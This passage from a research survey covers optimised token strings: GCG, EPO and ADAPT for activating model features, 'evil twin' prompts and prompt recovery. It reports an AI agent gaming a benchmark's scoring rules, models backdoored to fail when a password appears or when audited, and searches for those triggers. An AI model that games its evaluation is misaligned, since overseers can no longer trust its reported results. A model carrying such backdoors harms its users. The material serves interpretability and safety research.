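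The agents depended heavily on earlier research. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on the random targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Without the library, Claude found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use as the filter, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

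Some of the apparent progress came from exploiting the scoring rules. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude lengthened the string beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best string of the previous one. These changes lowered the training loss but didn't help on held-out examples.

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that did work in held-out tests. The optimised string had 15 tokens and the target only ten, so GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting string, where the model could copy it. Its held-out loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best redesigned optimiser. Panfilov and colleagues excluded it because they wanted better algorithms, but for anyone who only needs a string that works, choosing a good starting string helped more than redesigning the search.

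## Finding text that activates a chosen feature

Feature visualisation constructs an input that activates a chosen part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers then study the input to work out what that part responds to. The method comes from image models, where researchers used it to find neurons in the early layers that specialise in simple patterns such as stripes, as Poerner, Roth and Schütze recall in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018). In a language model the input is a string of tokens, and GCG can search for this string by using the negative of the activation as its loss.

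The target may be a neuron, which is one entry in a vector that a layer computes. It may also be a direction, in which case the activation is the dot product of the model's internal vector with a chosen vector. A latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a direction with a threshold. In the simplest design, the activation of latent $i$ is

$$a_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

where $x$ is the model's internal vector, $w_i$ is the latent's direction and $b_i$ is an offset. While the latent is off, this formula gives zero for every small change in $x$, so the gradient is zero too and GCG has nothing to rank tokens by. A search can avoid the problem by maximising $w_i\cdot x+b_i$, which still varies when the latent is off.

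The feature has an activation at every token in a string, so the researcher also has to choose which one to use. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token, while other researchers use the highest one in the string.

### Searching a corpus or building an input

The usual alternative to optimisation is to run the model on a large collection of text and record the passages that activate each feature most strongly. One pass through the text covers every feature, so each feature takes little compute when there are thousands to study. Optimisation has to start afresh for each one. At the 80 seconds per latent that Cardoso and colleagues report, covering all 16,384 latents of one of their SAEs would take about 15 days on a single GPU. For a single new direction, optimisation takes less compute, because a corpus search would need a full pass through the text for that direction alone.

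A corpus search also can't separate things that usually occur together. If the French passages are mostly recipes, the strongest examples won't show whether a feature responds to French or to food. An optimiser can try French words unrelated to food, or food words in other languages, and keep whichever raises the activation. It can also find inputs that are rare or missing in the corpus, such as an unusual misspelling or two topics that nobody writes about together.

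### Early attempts on language models

Poerner and colleagues trained a small model on 566,435 image captions. It had two recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. One predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene in the caption. Optimising embeddings directly failed, as it did in later work. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with the embedding of the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction.

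Gumbel-softmax, the noisy sampling method that GBDA also uses, worked better. In both networks, its five-word strings activated their targets significantly more than the best five words from the captions. For a neuron that raised the probability of the word "race", corpus search found "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised string was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. (The spelling comes from the captions.) The corpus result suggests that the neuron responds to horse racing, and the optimised string shows that it also responds to motorcycles.

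The optimised strings for the visual network also rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that the network ignores them. Corpus search had given the false impression that these words mattered, because people write captions in grammatical English and the phrases it returned therefore included them.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same technique on BERT, a much larger transformer that Google published in 2018. They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, and often failed to reach that sentence's activation again.

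Bäuerle and Wexler suspected two reasons why Gumbel-softmax can miss text that strongly activates a neuron. The first is that it begins with blends of many tokens and gradually lowers the temperature until one token remains at each position. In one run, "hands" was the most activating word for its position, but its weight had become very small by the time the temperature fell, leaving a choice between three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. The second is that an activating token may have no activating neighbours. They found a neuron that responded to "for" but not to the tokens with the closest embeddings, so small steps through embedding space would not lead to "for". GCG avoids the first problem because it tests real tokens. The second can still affect it, since the gradient at the current token may not point towards an isolated token that works.

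### EPO and the trade-off with fluency

Because GCG's strings are usually gibberish, Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find strings that a person could interpret. For a string $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction after the first $i$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy of the next token. The objective is the activation minus $\lambda$ times the string's average cross-entropy. With $\lambda=0$ only activation counts, and a larger $\lambda$ favours more fluent text.

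The best value of $\lambda$ differs from feature to feature, and nobody knows it in advance. EPO therefore optimises for eight values at once, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Two strings that Thompson and colleagues found for the same neuron illustrate the effect:

| String | Average cross-entropy | Activation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
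| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The two scores are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.66. EPO would select the second string at the three smallest of its eight $\lambda$ values and the first string at the other five.

EPO keeps a population of eight strings, one for each value of $\lambda$. At each step it computes a token gradient that includes the fluency term for every string, and makes 32 candidates from each string by substituting single tokens. It then scores all 256 candidates under each value of $\lambda$ and keeps the best one for each value. The same candidate can be kept for more than one value, and when Thompson and colleagues prevented this, the results were much worse. The result is a trade-off curve, called a Pareto frontier, of strings for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating.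 With one string and $\lambda=0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

Because the search often gets stuck, EPO restarts every 30 steps. It picks a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the best string for that value, and rebuilds the population from it. The whole curve is worse just after a restart, but within ten steps it is usually better than it was before. A run of 300 steps tests 76,800 candidates and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

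Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model, using strings of 12 tokens. Passages of that length from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The researchers therefore count anything below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

The neuron in the table responds to phrases that introduce examples. Across 60 runs, EPO found that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be hard to find in a corpus. Combinations such as "ie for example" activated it strongly too. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised strings activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than comparable passages among the 64 that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who did only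 one run might have missed the pattern. All 60 runs would take more than three hours.

Optimisation had less of an advantage on random directions. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 directions at each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. EPO reached higher activations when they allowed any string, but the corpus scan did slightly better when they excluded more unusual text by accepting only strings with a cross-entropy below 6.

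### Testing the methods on many latents

Thompson and colleagues looked closely at only a few neurons. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods more widely, using 715 tasks in which a method has to write or edit text to produce a chosen effect in a model. In 205 of them, the effect is the activation of an SAE latent. In another 500, the method has to change one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different next word. The last ten involve models with a planted backdoor.

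Graham and colleagues selected the latents by hand to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or to a longer passage. Their detailed results cover the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. They tested two extensions of EPO that can change many tokens at once, which helps when no single substitution would improve the string.

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current strings to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, every 50 steps. GPT-4o looks for common patterns and writes fluent variations, which join the population for further optimisation.
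- **EPO-Inpainting** freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 steps, and each of the others with a probability of 25%. A diffusion language model called LLaDA then fills in the rest. In a 36-token string, it rewrites about 20 tokens at a time.

For each latent, Graham and colleagues compared the strongest string from each method with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

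| Method | Latents with a string in this range | Stronger than plain EPO | Stronger than the corpus examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | – | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 57.0% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 60.0% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 80 | 6.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75 | 2.7% | 17.3% |

GPT-4o did poorly on its own even though it received the strongest corpus examples and a written description of each latent. EPO-Assist gave GPT-4o only the strings that EPO had found. The improvement over plain EPO is modest, since the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60% runs from 50.5% to 69.6%.

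The fluency limit was loose. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, so many strings that passed would look like gibberish. Thompson and colleagues used a perplexity limit of 400, although they measured it with a different model.

Graham and colleagues also divided each activation by the latent's maximum in the corpus. On this scale EPO averaged 3.11 and EPO-Inpainting 3.79, which would mean that typical strings activated a latent three or four times as strongly as anything in the corpus. But one corpus example scored 35, and no corpus example could score above 1 if it and the maximum were measured in the same way. The percentages in the table are more reliable because they compare strings for the same latent, so the divisor doesn't affect them.

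Some of the optimised strings led to better explanations of latents than the existing ones. One latent appeared to respond to recent celebrities, judging by its corpus examples, but EPO's methods produced strings about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. GPT-4o followed that description and failed to activate the latent, while the optimised strings showed that it mostly responds to the number "1".

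In the story tasks, the method is given the surrounding text but may change only one sentence. One story ends with a hiker reaching the summit, and the goal is to make the model predict "injured" instead of "triumphant". In the original sentence, he checks the weather forecast and packs extra water. EPO changed it to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is a sensible solution.

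Other solutions exploited the objective. To make "rash" the likely description of a healthcare plan, EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which suggested a skin condition instead of a hasty decision. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in eight, and EPO-Assist in two. GPT-4o alone beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%, although its instructions included the target word, which gave it an advantage. These tasks depend more on understanding the story than on access to the model's internals.

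The backdoor tasks were the hardest. Graham and colleagues trained some models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO to search for text that made the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of its strings and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the answer, so a string containing only part of it scores no better than one containing none. Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and neither method found text like that trigger.

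Changing the objective made a large difference. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a direction that separates prompts with the auditing trigger from prompts without it, and used EPO to maximise the activation along that direction. The resulting strings made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. An internal direction can therefore guide the search even when the output provides almost no signal. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this result does not show that EPO could find an unknown backdoor.

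### ADAPT

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, finds its starting strings by beam search, as BEAST does, and then revises them, as GCG does:

1. Run three separate beam searches, which add tokens from the model's predictions at the end of a string or in the middle.
2. Pass the ten best strings to the main search, in three groups according to the beam search that produced them.
3. At each step, make candidates in one of two ways, chosen at random. Either use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, as GCG does, or sample replacements from the model's predictions.
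4. Keep at least two strings from every group and give the other places to the candidates that improved most, with a limit on each group's share.

Sampling from the model's predictions can supply useful tokens, such as punctuation, that the gradient misses. The separate groups prevent one early success from filling the population with near copies. ADAPT also penalises text with high cross-entropy, using a penalty that starts weak and grows during the run.

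Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG, BEAST, EPO and ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The latents varied in the same three ways as those in ContextBench. GCG narrowly beat BEAST, but ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6% and than BEAST on 84.0%. ADAPT was also the most consistent across layers.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of these latents, although EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The two comparisons were set up differently, so neither shows that one method is better for every purpose. In ContextBench, GCG optimised one string at a time while EPO had a population of eight, and only reasonably fluent strings counted. Cardoso and colleagues used six strings for each method, with GCG optimising its six independently, and ignored fluency. Much of EPO's search goes into fluent variations of a similar string, which is wasted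 when only the activation counts.

ADAPT can also look for text that activates two latents together. Simply adding the activations would treat 10 and 0 as equal to 5 and 5. Following earlier work on EPO, Cardoso and colleagues used a function that rewards balance:

$$\big(f_i(t)^{0.1}+f_j(t)^{0.1}\big)^{10}$$

If two latents have activations of 10 and 0, the score is 10, while activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120. For one latent that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced a string containing "Stark magnet", after the film character Tony Stark. Both latents have to activate at the same position, so some pairs could not work, such as two latents that each respond to a different single token.

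### Does fluency make a feature easier to understand?

The case for a fluency penalty is that people have to read the results. Fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible strings, so Thompson and colleagues expect a search without a penalty to return gibberish. They also report that the strings are easier to understand when cross-entropy is measured with a larger model, but they did not test this with readers. Graham and colleagues add that a fluent input is more likely to occur in real use and to reveal a general pattern.

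Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the penalty is worth using. To test whether it might keep the search away from dead ends, they ran GCG on 50 latents with penalty weights from 0.3 to 9. Higher weights lowered the activations.

They then asked three people, one of them an author, to rate strings for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the strongest corpus examples, and three strings in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. Scores ran from 1, for no recognisable pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

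The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, strings with higher activations received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645, and strings with higher activations than every corpus example were mostly easy to interpret. ADAPT's strings received significantly higher ratings than GCG's. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that a stronger search improves interpretability more than a fluency penalty does.

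The correlation is good evidence that high activation and a recognisable pattern tend to go together, but its size is uncertain. With 60 latents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.77. The choice of latents may also have inflated the correlation. Fifty came from a set weighted towards latents that GCG found difficult, and Cardoso and colleagues added ten others because their activations were high. Combining these groups widens the range of activations, which usually strengthens a correlation.

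ADAPT's higher ratings are harder to explain by chance, though their reported significance is probably overstated. The test statistic, 4,459.5, is larger than 60 pairs of ratings could produce, so the test must have treated several ratings of the same latent as independent. ADAPT itself includes a fluency penalty, so its success can't show that penalties are useless.

The penalty that the raters judged may have been too weak. With a weight of 1, lowering a string's cross-entropy from 9 to 5 counts as much as raising the latent's activation by 4. That is a large change for a latent that reaches 10 but a very small one for a latent that reaches 200. Most of the rated latents came from the last layers in the sample, where activations tend to be much larger. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for activations about as large as the cross-entropy, and they warn that targets on other scales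 need different settings.

The raters also had an easier task than a researcher with an unknown feature, because they already had an explanation and only had to recognise the pattern. Only strings that closely matched the corpus examples could get the highest score. A string that differed from them could score no more than 4, even if it revealed something new about the latent. Finding such strings is one of the main reasons to optimise.

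The disagreement comes partly from the word "fluency". When Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate how natural 80 story sentences sounded, the ratings closely tracked cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But a sentence can sound natural without showing a reader what a latent detects. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to steer models away from traits such as telling users what they want to hear. Their most effective strings were often fragmented or multilingual, so they treat cross-entropy as a measure of how far a string is from the model's training text, not of whether a person can read it.

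One neuron from the EPO experiments shows why both fluent and less fluent strings can be useful. Its results ranged from "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of 85 and an activation of 4.95, to "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of about 5,900 and an activation of 6.75. The first string is more fluent but hardly explains the neuron. Comparing the two helps more, because both contain "escaped entirely un", which suggests that the neuron responds to the beginning of "unscathed". Finding the same words in separate runs would be stronger evidence, since strings in one population may share words only because they descend from the same ancestor.

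On current evidence, researchers have little reason to require fluent text when searching for what activates a latent most. A fluency penalty is more useful for finding inputs that the model might plausibly receive. The human ratings cover only one small model and one penalty weight, so these conclusions may not hold for larger models or stronger penalties.

### What an extreme string shows about a feature

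A string that activates a feature more than any corpus example shows that such text is enough to activate it, but not what usually does. In Pythia-12B, activations above 5 in the example neuron come almost only from example phrases, but many other kinds of text can produce activations up to 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest strings would describe the neuron as an example detector and miss the rest of its behaviour.

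The strings that activate a feature most strongly may also combine phrases that never occur together. Suppose "for example" adds 5 to a neuron's activation and "i.e." adds 4, but writers never use both at once. The highest activation in the corpus would be 5, while an optimiser could reach 9 with "i.e. for example". We can learn from the higher value that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which we couldn't learn from the corpus, but it doesn't mean that the model has a special use for the combination.

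A successful search doesn't prove that the target means anything. Thompson and colleagues could push Pythia-12B's activations far along random directions at every layer they tested, and there is no reason to think most of those directions represent concepts. Building inputs that cause an activation doesn't protect against plausible explanations of meaningless directions. Cardoso and colleagues do see an advantage in building such inputs, and point out that corpus searches can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

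To find which tokens in a string mattered, Thompson and colleagues replaced each one with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 3, the important tokens included "depending", list numbers and words such as "modules", but they still could not find a common theme. They note that people trying to explain neurons often use corpus passages with lower activations as well as the strongest ones, and they hope for searches that find different ways to produce the same activation.

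An explanation should also predict how the feature behaves on text not used in the search. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* applies this idea by optimising the label instead of the input. A language model uses a candidate label to predict when the feature will activate, and gradient descent adjusts the label to improve the predictions. In early tests, it found suitable one-token labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers. Researchers can also use predictions to test an explanation based on an optimised string. If the celebrity latent in ContextBench covers famous people in general, ordinary sentences about historical figures should activate it, but similar sentences about unknown people should not.

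## Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

GCG can also search for a string that has the same effect on a model as a readable prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process". The model should give the same replies to both, with the same probabilities. The strings usually look like nonsense to a person. If the model still responds to them as it does to the original, they can help show which properties of a prompt affect its replies.

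### Measuring the match between two prompts

A prompt gives every possible reply a probability, so comparing two prompts means comparing two probability distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(d)$ is the probability of reply $d$ after the original prompt and $Q(d)$ is its probability after the candidate string, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_d P(d)\,\ln\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}$$

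The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model can reply only "yes" or "no", and the original prompt gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Candidate's "yes" | Candidate's "no" | Calculation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.8 ln 0.81 + 0.2 ln 20 | 0.43 |

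The candidate with 0.99 and 0.01 has probabilities closer to the original's than the even split does, but its divergence is higher because it gives "no" one-twentieth of its original probability. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With the even split as the original and 0.8 and 0.2 as the candidate, it is 0.22 instead of 0.19.

This sum covers every reply a language model could write, which is too many to add up. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, estimated it by sampling 100 replies to the original prompt and averaging $\ln P(d)-\ln Q(d)$ over them. The candidate string affects only the second term, so minimising the estimated divergence means maximising the total log probability of the 100 replies. This is equivalent to minimising GCG's usual target-text loss, summed over 100 targets. The search can therefore run without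 the original prompt if the replies are available.

### How close the strings come

Melamed and colleagues applied GCG to 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, using Vicuna-7B. They started some searches from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and others from a prompt that GPT-4 generated from the replies to the original instruction (a warm start). They called the resulting prompts "evil twins".

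| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL | Optimised string | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply is about 80 times less probable after the string than after the original prompt. This difference builds up over the whole reply, so in a reply of 100 tokens, each token loses only about 4% of its probability on average. GPT-4's question about stars means nearly the same as the original to a person, but a typical reply is 12 million times less probable after it. The optimised string about soil also includes "két", Hungarian for "two", a detail that GPT-4 missed.

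Warm-started strings came closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses on 92% of the prompts, but cold-started strings did so on only 54%, so much of the success depended on a readable starting point. Some searches also failed. The warm-started string for "I started eating healthier", for example, still had a divergence of 23.9.

Adding a fluency penalty to the search, to make the strings more readable, gave a worse match on 70% of the prompts. When Melamed and colleagues instead removed about 15,000 tokens that don't appear in ordinary English text from the search, the match did not change significantly. So the strange characters in many of the strings are not essential to their effect.

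Reproducing one exact text is a narrower task. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) collected 800 target texts and used GCG to search for a 20-token string that would make a chat model write each one. For opening sentences from Wikipedia, they succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 40% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across all their datasets, the success rate for targets of up to ten tokens was 91% on Vicuna and 71% on Llama, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. When the targets were random sequences of tokens, it was under 3%. The strings seem to work mainly by steering the model towards text it is already relatively likely to write, which takes less information than specifying every token.

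They also compared the strings with a plain request to repeat the target. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the successful strings made the Wikipedia sentences more probable than the request did. Their loss was 0.60 per token, compared with 1.9 for the request. On Vicuna-7B, the request did better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for the strings. So a readable instruction is not always the most effective way to get an exact output, perhaps because some chat models tend to add an introduction first.

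### Which tokens matter

Melamed and colleagues rejected the idea that an unreadable string works through a few useful words while the model ignores most of the odd tokens around them. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the model's output more in the optimised strings than in the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the tokens in more detail and found the strings less mysterious. They took passages from Wikipedia, recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued each one, and used GCG to find a ten-token string that produced exactly the same continuation. This gave them 208 pairs of prompts. They matched a single continuation, averaging 8.4 tokens, whereas Melamed and colleagues matched a distribution over replies.

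They first deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. GCG has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some of these tokens may be there only because the search found nothing useful for those positions.

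Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with every one of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. They found three roles:

- **The last token** was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually formed a natural pair with the first token of the continuation, even when the rest of the string looked like nonsense.
- **Key tokens** had few working substitutes, and these tended to have related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
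- **Fillers** had many unrelated substitutes, but the continuation changed if the researchers deleted them.

This helps to explain the apparent conflict with the placeholder test. On average, only 303 of the 10,000 substitutes for a token, about 3%, left the continuation unchanged. A test that tries one arbitrary replacement will therefore usually change the output, even at a position where hundreds of other replacements would leave it unchanged.

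Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed it from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". So parts of a string can contribute their own meanings, but the evidence that they generally do is weaker. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases.

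Rakotonirina and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural prompts. They could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. But the natural prompts averaged 39 tokens before pruning and about 15 after, compared with about eight in the optimised strings. The optimised strings are shorter and have fewer tokens that can be removed, which may make them more sensitive to small changes.

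The strings that Cherepanova and Zou found were more fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of them, and removing all punctuation broke 97% of those for Llama-2. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Cherepanova and Zou used only chat models. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiments, 60% of the strings for OLMo-7B could lose a token without breaking, but only 27% of those for its instruction-tuned version could.

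Even these fragile strings contain words that describe the source or topic of their target text. Many strings for Wikipedia sentences contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appear in the sentences. A string for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis includes "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". The strings also share about two tokens with their target on average, although sharing more did not significantly improve success.

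Token order matters too, but how much depends on the model. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both the optimised strings and the originals, and measured how far the outputs moved. The original was more sensitive to shuffling in nearly every pair on the Pythia models, but in only 25% of pairs on Mistral-7B. A string can be less sensitive than a natural prompt and still stop working when shuffled. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled their strings for Pythia-6.9B, the overlap with the original continuation fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a list of key words in any order was not enough. With the last token kept in place, the overlap was 0.06.

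### Whether other models respond

If a string works only because of a quirk of one model, it should fail on others. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 warm-started strings from Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro gave a fully faithful answer to 75, GPT-4 to 62 and Claude 3 Haiku to 36. Vicuna-7B, the model the search had fitted the strings to, gave one to 71, so Gemini Pro did at least as well.

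Peculiarities of Vicuna can't easily explain this result. But the strings started as readable prompts and often kept some of their words, so a stronger model may have been better at guessing the question from those words. The test had no control, such as the same readable words in random order. Also, a model can answer the right question without matching the original distribution of replies.

A cold-start experiment on the Pythia models used strings without inherited words. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, strings optimised on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 28.5, which was 44% higher than the 19.7 for strings optimised directly on the larger model. On the smallest model, strings optimised on the larger one averaged 18.0, which was 35% higher than the 13.3 for the smallest model's own strings. Melamed and colleagues conclude that strings transfer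 much better from large models to small ones, but they compare each string's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the old one. Most of the asymmetry arises because larger models had higher divergences even for their own strings.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included the missing control. They shuffled the words of a readable passage, inserted exclamation marks, and used a GCG-like search to change the result until Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate it back into the original. Because the two models have different tokenizers, the search used each model's gradients to propose candidates, converted these into text, and chose the one with the best total score across both models.

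They then asked five other models readable questions about the unreadable passages. One set of passages described invented companies and people, so the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of simple arithmetic problems.

| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
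| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so the words alone can't explain the improvement after the search. The search must have added or rearranged something that the other models could also use. In an arithmetic problem, for example, a model has to match each number to its object, and some arrangements of tokens could make this clearer.

Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with versions that kept only the most influential words. Llama-3-70B solved at most 28% of the arithmetic problems when given these shortened versions, compared with 75% when given the optimised strings. This comparison is less convincing because the shortened versions could omit essential information. In a problem about starfish with 5 arms and a seastar with 14, even the longest version left out the 14.

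In another experiment, the researchers trained models on unreadable versions of 1,000 instructions, paired with ordinary answers. Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8% on a test of general ability, compared with 76.0% after training on readable versions. Training on random tokens instead gave 62.7%, so the model had learned something from the unreadable instructions as well as from the answers. The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B, which scored 54.7% with unreadable instructions and 49.9% with random tokens.

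### Key words, quirks or shared structure

There are three plausible explanations for why an unreadable string works. It may keep the key words of a readable prompt, it may exploit quirks of one model, or it may arrange its tokens in a way that many models process similarly. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Test | Key words | Quirks of one model | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|
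| Run the string on unrelated models | Works | Fails | Works |
| Shuffle the tokens | Still works | Usually fails | Works less well |
| Replace words with near synonyms | Usually works | Usually fails | Works if the arrangement survives |
| Ban the original words from the search | Search does badly | Search can succeed | Search can succeed |

No single test is enough. Testing whether a prompt transfers to new models can rule out a quirk of one model, but it can't distinguish key words from shared structure. That requires also testing the same words in random order on the same new models, as Duan and colleagues did.

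Their results suggest that both key words and shared structure matter. The search did much worse when they banned the original words and started without them, so those words are important. But the optimised strings also beat the shuffled words on models not used in the search. Rakotonirina and colleagues' word substitutions also support the role of key words, while the damage from shuffling shows that order matters within one model.

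Quirks may matter more when the objective is to make a single chat model produce an exact text. The strings that Cherepanova and Zou found were fragile and depended on punctuation, as we would expect if they relied on quirks, but Cherepanova and Zou did not test whether the strings transferred to other models. The prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues tested almost never transferred to GPT-5. Strings that look equally unreadable can therefore work for different reasons, depending on the objective used to find them.

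### Recovering the original prompt

An investigator may have a model's output and want to know which prompt produced it. If the output is an image, PEZ can search for a prompt using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) optimised eight tokens for 3,000 steps to bring their vector close to that of a target image. They then gave the tokens to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used a larger CLIP model to compare the resulting image with the target.

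On a collection of web images, the average similarity was 0.697. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines a caption with phrases from a large bank, reached 0.707 with about 77 tokens but only 0.539 when limited to eight. PEZ prompts mix real words with nonsense, and the real words often name the picture's main contents, such as "campfire" and "milkyway". Longer prompts always fitted the CLIP vector better, but the generated images did not improve beyond about 16 tokens.

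These scores measure whether a prompt produces a similar picture, not whether it matches the words someone used. For example, PEZ can find a prompt for a photograph, which was never generated from one.

The exact input text can be recovered from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that different inputs produce different hidden states, a property called injectivity. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), their proof depends on conditions that all hold for GPT-2. Under those conditions, only one input could have produced a given set of hidden states, and the remaining problem is to compute that input.

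The model's structure makes this much easier than an ordinary GCG search. The hidden state at position five depends only on the first five tokens, so once the first four are known, a program can try possible fifth tokens until one reproduces the hidden state exactly. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million tests, instead of 50,000²⁰. Nikolaou and colleagues used a method of this kind, called SipIt, to recover every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, including ten made of random tokens. The baseline that searched for a whole prompt by PEZ's method recovered none. In a test on compressed models, SipIt tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

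Written replies don't provide such a check for each token, and they contain far less information. Rakotonirina and colleagues collected 208 pairs of different prompts in which both prompts in each pair lead to the same continuation, so nobody could tell from the continuation which prompt the model had received.

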